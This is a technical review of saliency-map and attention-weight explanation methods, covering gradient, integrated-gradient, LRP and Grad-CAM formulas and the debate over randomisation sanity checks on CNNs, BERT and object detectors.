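# Saliency maps and attention weights as explanations across changes of neural network architecture

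## How saliency maps and attention weights came to be read as explanations

Saliency maps and attention weights are two kinds of score that researchers use to explain what a neural network did with a particular input. A saliency map gives each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, a number meant to show its importance for one output. Software usually draws these numbers as a heat map over the input. Attention weights are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that the network computes to set how much each word's vector counts in a weighted average. A procedure that assigns importance scores to the parts of an input is called an attribution method.

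Most of the well-known saliency methods date from 2013 to 2017 and were developed around image-recognition networks. In roughly the same years, language researchers began to treat attention weights as explanations. Both practices depend on the networks' architecture, meaning the fixed layout of their operations, not the numbers they learn. Much of the field has since moved to another architecture, the transformer.

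### A network and its gradient

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network of $m$ layers as

$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^m$$

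The entries of each $W$ are the weights and each $b$ is a bias. Training adjusts both on labelled examples, after which they stay fixed. The function $\phi$ is very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. A classifier computes one score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive numbers that sum to one.

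The gradient of a score is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which the score changes when input $i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. One backward pass computes the whole list by applying the chain rule from the output layer down to the input. At a ReLU, the gradient passes back unchanged if the unit's input was positive and becomes zero if it was negative.

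A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where in the image its pattern appears. Pooling layers shrink these grids, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Near the end, many CNNs feed the grids into fully connected layers, which lose the spatial arrangement, while others average each grid into a single number.

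### From the gradient to a map

The gradient method takes its cue from linear models. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A CNN is nowhere near linear, but close to any given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore scored the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ by the largest derivative, in absolute value, among its colour channels $k$:

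$$M_{ij}=\max_k\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|_{I_0}$$

They tried this on one CNN, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, they got a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The winner, which was trained on object positions, got 29.9%. Their result is respectable for a network trained without object positions, and it suggests that gradients tend to be large near objects. It does not show whether the network relied on those pixels. The method also assumes that the gradient at a single point is informative about the whole decision.

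There are two familiar troubles with that slope, and the first is noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and watched the derivatives at one pixel swing widely, although the classification stayed correct all the way. They conjectured that much of the speckle in gradient maps is meaningless local variation, which is unsurprising in networks built from ReLUs, whose slopes jump. SmoothGrad averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

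$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{1}^{n}M_c\big(x+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" averaged the saliency maps of noisy copies of an image to make a sharper map. On Inception v3, an ImageNet CNN, the maps looked cleanest with about 50 copies and noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range. The paper also tested the method on a small CNN for handwritten digits. Its evidence was visual, since there was no ground truth to score the maps against, and it acknowledged that the sharpening might have other causes.

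The other trouble is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it has already gone flat at $x=1$, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and the only input there is gets no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal (a black image, say) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

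$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. The scores always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness and others call conservation.

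Integrated gradients can be applied to many architectures, because the function only has to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, as it is in ReLU networks. It is harder for the user to find a baseline that really means "nothing here". The 2017 paper also argued that the method is unique under certain axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave new sets of axioms under which the method is unique within a class of methods.

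Gradient times input is a related method that needs less computation. It multiplies each derivative by the input's value, $x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input became zero. For a linear function, it gives each input's exact contribution. For nonlinear functions, it is subject to saturation, as the gradient is (in the example above it gives $2\times0=0$). It also equates zero with absence. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is coded as zero, the method never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. Shrikumar and colleagues also trained a CNN to detect DNA sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG. Gradient times input missed the GATA pattern, but their own method, DeepLIFT,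 found it by comparing each unit's activation with a reference value.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does away with the derivative. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the output unit a relevance equal to its score, then have each unit $k$ share its relevance $R_k$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed on the forward pass. With $a_i$ the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight from $i$ to $k$,

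$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}}R_k$$

Each unit's shares sum to one, so the total relevance in every layer equals the output. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation alone is a weak guarantee. They construct a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input relevance of the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction.

LRP also has a structural requirement. The rule applies directly where a unit's activation is some function of a sum of separate terms, one for each incoming unit:

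$$x_j=g_j\Big(\sum_i h_{ij}(x_i)\Big)$$

Ordinary convolutional and fully connected layers have this form. Bach and colleagues mention that local renormalisation layers need an approximation. An attention layer does not obviously fit, because it multiplies one quantity computed from the input by another. Bach and colleagues tested the procedure on older bag-of-words image classifiers, fully connected networks for handwritten digits, and a pretrained ImageNet network. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the same procedure to a CNN for text. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that, for networks with piecewise linear units, the basic rule reduces to gradient times input.

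### Two methods made for convolutional networks

Guided backpropagation owes its existence to a change of architecture. An earlier technique, the deconvolutional network, projected a unit's activity back to the image with the help of "switches", the recorded positions of the maxima in each max-pooling layer. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a CNN with no pooling layers at all, and on its higher layers the older technique no longer gave recognisable pictures. So they altered the backward pass. Let $z$ be a ReLU's input on the forward pass and $G$ the signal that comes back to it from above. Ordinary backpropagation sends on $G$ wherever $z>0$. Guided backpropagation adds a condition:

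$$G_{\text{new}}=G\cdot\mathbf 1(z>0)\cdot\mathbf 1(G>0)$$

Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, leaving only paths that increase the chosen unit's activation. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient. The rule is meaningful only in networks with ReLUs, and its appeal was that it produced sharp pictures. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later found that those pictures hardly change when the network's weights are random.

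Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, find how strongly each one drives the class score by averaging its gradient over the $Z$ cells of the grid, and add the maps up with those averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k\Big)$$

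The final ReLU keeps only regions that count as evidence for the class. For VGG-16, a widely used CNN, the map is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM is best justified when the network averages each feature map and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. The class score is then a sum over positions in the grid, and the map before its final ReLU shows the terms of that sum, up to a constant factor. Class activation mapping, which Grad-CAM generalises, worked only on such networks. With other layers in between, $\alpha_k^c$ becomes a linear approximation. Grad-CAM always depends on the last layer still being a spatial map, in which a cell in the top left corner relates to the top left of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet, which are all CNNs.

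### Attention in a recurrent network

Language networks supplied a different kind of score, the attention weight, which the network computes as it processes the text. A recurrent network processes a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state after each one. The LSTM is a recurrent network with a gated memory cell that helps it carry information over long stretches of text. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, processes the text once in each direction and joins the two hidden states at every position. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added an attention mechanism to a recurrent translation network, and the idea spread quickly.

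Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the standard version for classifying texts. The encoder turns $T$ tokens into hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_T$. A small function $\varphi$ scores each state against a query vector $Q$, which in question answering represents the question. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output layer, with parameters $\theta$ and output function $\sigma$, receives the weighted average of the states:

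$$\alpha_t=\text{softmax}\big(\varphi(h,Q)\big)_t,\qquad h_\alpha=\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_th_t,\qquad \hat y=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha)$$

One common choice, additive attention, is $\varphi(h_t,Q)=v^\top\tanh(W_1h_t+W_2Q)$, where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. Another is the scaled dot product of $h_t$ and $Q$.

These weights are easy to take for explanations because there is one per word, they sum to one, and everything the output layer receives has gone through the weighted average. In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, a BiLSTM rates a film review as negative and puts a large weight on "waste", the word a reader would have picked. They quote a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues for the common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They list half a dozen more papers from 2015 to 2018 with similar claims, and admit that one of them had made such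 a claim himself. As far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally tested the underlying assumption that heavily weighted words are responsible for the output.

That assumption requires each hidden state to represent its own word, which a BiLSTM does not guarantee. In "not a good film", the state at "good" also includes information from "not" and "film", so a large weight there could reflect any of these words. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned in 2017 that in an LSTM with attention, a word also influences the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state, and that attention alone gives an incomplete picture. For comparison, Jain and Wallace included an encoder without recurrence, in which $h_t$ depends only on token $t$, so a weight on a state is a weight on a word. They found that attention behaved much better as an explanation in this encoder than in the BiLSTM, and their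 paper set off a long dispute.

### Attention in a transformer

A transformer has no recurrence, and its tokens exchange information only through attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, compute three vectors from each token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, these give

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)V$$

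where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Every token compares its query with the keys of all tokens and receives a weighted average of their values. This is self-attention, because queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Each layer does it several times in parallel with different learned matrices (the parallel copies are called heads), joins the results, adds the layer's input back in, and passes each token through a small ReLU network of its own.

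The formula resembles the recurrent one, but its place in the network is different. A BiLSTM classifier of the kind above has a single attention layer, just before the output, and produces 20 weights for a 20-word sentence. The encoder of the original transformer has 6 layers with 8 heads each, and in each head every token has weights over every token, so the same sentence (at one token per word) yields $6\times8\times20\times20=19{,}200$ weights. No single row of these weights represents the model's attention as a whole. From the second layer up, the weights apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, so the worry that hidden states no longer stand for their words applies again at each of these layers. Vaswani and colleagues nevertheless suggested, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and showed examples of heads whose weights seemed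 to follow the grammar of a sentence.

### Faithful and plausible

Readers find the heads that follow grammar and the weight on "waste" persuasive because both match their expectations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be one without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heat-maps and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a model's prediction about reoffending. They advise against using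 human judgement to measure faithfulness, and they would treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since no explanation short of the full model could be perfectly faithful.

Much of the early evidence for saliency maps concerned their plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues looked for highlights that sat neatly on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues tested both plausibility and faithfulness. To test what people could make of the maps, they asked online workers to name the object each map depicted. Workers were right 61% of the time with a combination of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, against 44% with guided backpropagation alone. To test faithfulness, the researchers covered patches of 2,510 images, measured how much the network's score changed, and compared the results with the maps. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with these measurements was 0.254, which was higher than guided backpropagation's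 0.168 but still weak.

Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that every heat-map assumes that some parts of an input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. When the parts interact, there may be no single right way to divide the credit, even if the function is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley-Shubik method from economics splits it equally. The researchers call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective.

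### Which network came first

| Date | Method or architecture | Networks in the first tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Gradient saliency (Simonyan and colleagues) | One ImageNet CNN |
| 2014 | Attention (Bahdanau and colleagues) | Recurrent translation network |
| 2014 | Guided backpropagation (Springenberg and colleagues) | ImageNet CNN without pooling layers |
| 2015 | Layer-wise relevance propagation (Bach and colleagues) | Bag-of-words classifiers, fully connected digit networks, an ImageNet network |
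| May 2016 | Gradient times input (Shrikumar and colleagues) | VGG16 on small images, a CNN for DNA |
| October 2016 | Grad-CAM (Selvaraju and colleagues) | VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet |
| March 2017 | Integrated gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) | Image CNNs, a text CNN, an LSTM translator, a chemistry network |
| June 2017 | SmoothGrad (Smilkov and colleagues) | Inception v3, a digit CNN |
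| June 2017 | Transformer (Vaswani and colleagues) | Translation and parsing of sentences |
| 2019 | Test of attention weights as explanations (Jain and Wallace) | BiLSTMs, with a non-recurrent encoder for contrast |

None of the seven saliency methods was first tested on a transformer, and all of them predate vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Only the first tests of integrated gradients traced an output back through a recurrent network to individual words. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to image captions, the gradients passed through an LSTM, but the map was still built from a CNN's feature maps. Jain and Wallace tested attention mainly in recurrent networks and never in a transformer, although they took one of their two scoring functions from the 2017 transformer paper.

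## Randomisation tests of saliency methods on convolutional networks

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this in 2018. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on scrambled labels. Neither test requires knowing the correct map for an image, which nobody knows for an ordinary photograph. The tests soon became a standard check for new saliency methods, and other researchers then spent several years working out what the tests measure.

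### The weight test

To run the weight test, a researcher computes the map for an image, re-initialises some or all of the network's weights, and computes the map again for the same image and class. The map should change. For example, the gradient of the linear function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. If a method's maps stay the same, the method is no use for debugging, because any errors the network learned are in its weights.

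Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down, re-initialising one more layer at each step until no learned weights remain. Independent randomisation re-initialises a single layer and leaves the others as trained, which helps show which layers a map depends on. They drew the new weights from a narrow normal distribution around zero, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

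"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and re-initialised it in 17 blocks. It also tested a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, and a small CNN with two convolutional layers. Both were trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

They compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They computed it once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values, which treat strong evidence against a class like strong evidence for it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch on brightness, contrast and how their pixel values vary together. The last measure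 correlates the directions of the edges in each region of the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

Randomising a network's weights changed its gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed on any network or dataset, even when no learned weights were left. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by guided backpropagation's fine one, hardly changed either. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. They made guided backpropagation maps for one X-ray before and after completely randomising the network's weights, and the two maps are virtually indistinguishable.

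Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks were randomised. The maps also stayed similar as measured by SSIM and by the rank correlation of absolute values. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Randomisation had scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it, and a viewer looking at absolute values would not have noticed. Adebayo and colleagues do not list either method as passing or failing.

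The evidence that Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test is more mixed than the usual summary suggests. When the weights of Inception v3 were randomised, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of guided backpropagation did, so only the other evidence supports the pass. Grad-CAM's maps may have stayed similar because the method enlarges a small grid to the size of the photograph, which makes the maps smooth whatever the weights are.

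### The label test

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a second network of the same architecture until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Large networks can do this by memorising. The second network does no better than guessing on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images. The researchers then compared its saliency maps on test images with those of a normally trained network. Their motivating example is a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps look the same as those of a network trained on the real diagnoses, the maps explain nothing about the relation between a scan and its diagnosis.

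"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports the label randomisation test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained obvious. The guided backpropagation maps did change visibly in this test, although they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The abstract's claim that some methods are independent of both the model and the process that generated the data is therefore stronger than this test supports for guided backpropagation. The test shows only that an analyst could easily mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for that of a network trained on the true ones.

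### Why a random network still outlines the object

Multiplication by the image partly explains why some saliency maps still look like the image after the network is randomised. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply the image by something computed from the network. Adebayo and colleagues took an image $x$ and two unrelated random vectors $u$ and $v$, and found that the pixel-by-pixel products $x\odot u$ and $x\odot v$ both still look like the image. The effect is strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero and stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

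Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the image, so it needs another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues looked for one in a very small CNN. It slides a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results:

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big),\qquad \frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

Here $a$ is 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a flat area, such as clear sky, the nine values of $a$ around each pixel are all the same, so the gradient is the same for every pixel there. Near an edge, some of the nine are 1 and others 0, so the gradient is different. The map therefore outlines edges even if $w$ is random. Adebayo and colleagues thought that something similar might happen in deeper networks, but did not prove it. They describe their findings on guided backpropagation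 as similar to those of other researchers, who had already analysed it mathematically using a different method.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, so its output cannot explain a classifier's decision. That output nevertheless looked very similar to some of the saliency maps from Inception v3. By SSIM, the most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which also barely responded to randomisation. The resemblance helps to explain why people had found these maps convincing. In a photograph of a bird, edge detection highlights the bird's outline, and a viewer who already knows that the network classified the image as "bird" will tend to read the highlighted edges as the reasons for that classification.

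Adebayo and colleagues add that a map which ignores the weights may still reflect the architecture. The architecture alone can be informative, since other researchers had used randomly initialised CNNs to remove noise from pictures and fill in missing parts. Such a map could be useful for a task where knowledge of the architecture is enough, but not for debugging a trained network. The edges in these maps come from convolution and ReLUs, the components that guided backpropagation was made for, so the method failed even without a change of architecture.

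### Signs and black pixels

The first objection came before the 2018 paper was finished, in response to an earlier workshop paper. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had reported that random networks produce explanations visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained ones. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent, arguing that the similarity on MNIST came from two choices in the analysis.

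Black pixels inflated the rank correlation between saliency maps. The baseline was a black image, so every network, trained or not, gave black pixels a score of exactly zero. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so the maps shared many zeros. Sundararajan and Taly showed the effect with two random positive vectors of 784 numbers, the size of an MNIST image. Setting the same half of the positions to zero in both vectors produced a rank correlation above 0.8.

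The other choice was to take absolute values. With signed scores, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomised network, averaged over 50 images, fell to zero. With absolute values but without the black pixels, it fell sharply and then levelled off at about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly also explained this remainder. Two random vectors, each multiplied by the same image, have an average correlation of 0.424, so the remaining correlation comes from the image, which is a factor in both maps.

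Redrawing the maps with separate colours for positive and negative scores showed that parts of the digit 8 changed sign as the network's weights were randomised. The sum of the scores, which by conservation equals the change in output from baseline to image, also shrank towards zero. The usual pictures hide this because software rescales each map to the same range of brightness.

The later and better-known paper reports both signed and absolute correlations, so its finding about integrated gradients is milder. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy. They also conceded that people look at pictures, not vectors of numbers, and that researchers needed to do more work on how to visualise the scores. The two sides nearly agreed on this point. The signed scores depend on the weights, but a carelessly drawn heat map hides that dependence.

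### The choice of images

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a more general problem, that a good saliency method can fail a randomisation test because of the images used. An MNIST image contains a single digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight it. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else, and the two maps will then agree. Many ImageNet photographs are similar, with a single object in the middle of the frame.

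They put this in terms of causal inference. The task $T$ influences both the trained network and the images on which the researcher tests it, so it confounds the comparison. The remedy is to average over several tasks. If $S(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

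Adebayo and colleagues had in effect used a single natural task for each set of images. Yona and Greenfeld designed other tasks, in which a trained network must rely on parts of the image that a network with random weights has no particular tendency to favour. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a CNN to tell whole digits from halves. In another, each image held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle, and they trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify the added shape. In the third, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the espresso's group of classes determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18, a common CNN, on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

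Guided backpropagation passed every time. Its maps highlighted the digit for the network that classified digits and the shape for the network that classified shapes. On the photograph pairs, its maps covered both pictures for a random ResNet18 and for one without the fine-tuning, but only the espresso for the fine-tuned network. The plain gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the weight test gives no reason to prefer either method, and that a carefully run version may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

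They judged the maps by eye and studied only the weight test and these two methods. Still, one clear case is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. It is less clear that the choice of task explains the original result. If a good map and a random network's map should both highlight the one object in the picture, the plain gradient's maps should have stayed similar too. But they changed when Adebayo and colleagues tested the method on the same digits and photographs.

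### Noise, and what randomisation leaves in place

An answer to this puzzle came a year later. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the gradient does well in the test partly because its maps are noisy. Their argument starts from the formula for SSIM. For two patches $A$ and $B$, with means $m$, variances $v$, covariance $\text{cov}(A,B)$ and two small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, it is

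$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{c_1+2m_Am_B}{c_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\cdot\frac{c_2+2\,\text{cov}(A,B)}{c_2+v_A+v_B}$$

In the weight test, a low SSIM counts as good because it means the map has changed. If a method adds random noise to its maps, the covariance is about zero and the second factor shrinks to $c_2/(c_2+v_A+v_B)$, which is close to zero when the patches vary at all. A method that ignored the network and output fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise. The score alone cannot separate the drop in SSIM caused by the lost weights from the drop caused by noise already present.

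Binder and colleagues also argue that cascading randomisation leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, because it begins at the output. If those layers do not respond to some part of the image, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave that part blank both before and after randomisation. They tried this with VGG-16, keeping everything up to layer 12 and randomising the rest five times. In the LRP maps for a fish, a golf ball and a church, the surface of the lake and the grass were irrelevant both before and after randomisation.

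Strong activations also tend to survive randomisation. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron fed by two groups of units, one at least $K$ times as active as the other, through random normal weights with mean zero. They prove that the chance of the weaker group contributing more is the tail of a Cauchy distribution beyond $K$, with a scale that depends on the sizes of the groups. For groups of equal size and a tenfold gap in activity, the chance is about 3%. The proof covers one neuron, and for whole networks they rely on examples.

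Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make randomisation tests even harder to interpret. They distinguish ResNets from older CNNs. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of the last convolutional layers of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The network had changed rather little, and so had the LRP map. A method whose map changed completely would have misrepresented the small change in the network. Transformers have skip connections around every layer, so randomising them one layer at a time is likely to present the same difficulty.

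The study was prompted by a conflict between two kinds of test. The first test used three CNNs and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It replaced the highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the class score fell. A steep fall suggests that the saliency map had found the regions the network used. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, but guided backpropagation does badly on the second test, in which the network's weights are randomised.

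Guided backpropagation might pick the right patches without reflecting anything that the network had learned, because it draws the outlines of objects, and good classifiers of photographs presumably look at the objects. An edge detector would have been the obvious control, but the comparison did not include one. The arguments about intact lower layers do not apply to guided backpropagation either, because its maps remained the same even after all the layers had lost their learned weights. Five of the six researchers had also helped invent LRP, one of the methods that their critique favours. These objections do not affect their point about noise, which is arithmetic. They also admit that blurring patches produces unnatural images and that other ways of altering an image would give different scores.

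### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept these criticisms and propose two new versions of the weight test. Two of the four had worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues. To deal with noise, the first version, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), computes maps for 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, and compares the average map before and after randomisation. It also randomises from the input upwards, so that no trained lower layers remain to affect the later steps.

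If noise had artificially improved the gradient's score, averaging should make that score worse. Hedström and colleagues found this on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, where SSIM rose strongly for the gradient and SmoothGrad but barely changed for guided backpropagation and one form of LRP. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, then noise accounts for only a small part of the difference that Adebayo and colleagues had found, and guided backpropagation still looks like an outlier.

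The second version, Efficient MPRT, gives up comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and asks how much the entropy rises when all the weights are random:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map of the random network. The idea is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so the map of a faithful method should become more disordered. A map that is pure noise from the start gains little, which closes the loophole that Binder and colleagues had found. But a histogram ignores where the scores are. If randomisation moved every highlight to another part of the image and left the distribution of scores alone, $q$ would be zero, and the test would treat the method as insensitive to a change that anyone could see.

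### Text, object detectors and a vision transformer variant

Adebayo and colleagues tested only image classifiers. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran both tests on BERT, a text transformer they had fine-tuned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For comparison, they repeated the weight test on an Inception network. They used integrated gradients in its usual form and in a "local" form that doesn't multiply by the difference between input and baseline.

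On images, the multiplication had a large effect. With it, the object remained visible throughout, as in 2018. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade on, and SSIM was about half as high. This experiment confirms what Adebayo and colleagues had suggested using random vectors. Guided backpropagation still failed, although it does not include this multiplication.

On text, both forms changed as soon as the first layer was randomised, and the typical similarity to the original scores was near zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to how the method scores words. BERT represents each token as a long vector, and integrated gradients gives a score to every number in it. These are added up to get one score per token, so positive and negative scores cancel. Unlike a picture of a bird, the vector also has no visible structure that could show through in the result.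 In the label test on text, the two models' explanations also looked quite different.

They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, for text. When they applied the signed rank correlation to the image maps, it also dropped to about zero after the first step, in both forms. Much of the contrast may therefore come from the measures, and from the absence of an outline in coloured words that could mislead a reader. The comparison also changed both the kind of data and the architecture, from a CNN to a transformer, so it does not show which of them made a difference. The main results come from single examples, which the researchers checked on ten.

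An object detection network draws a box around each object as well as naming it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) gave random weights to three CNN-based detectors and scored the resulting saliency maps for 15 detections by visual criteria. For example, a method lost points if the random network's map looked like the output of an edge detector, and gained points if the map's texture had changed. A higher score means the method is more sensitive to the weights. Adding SmoothGrad to either of the two methods tested did not change the scores.

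| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

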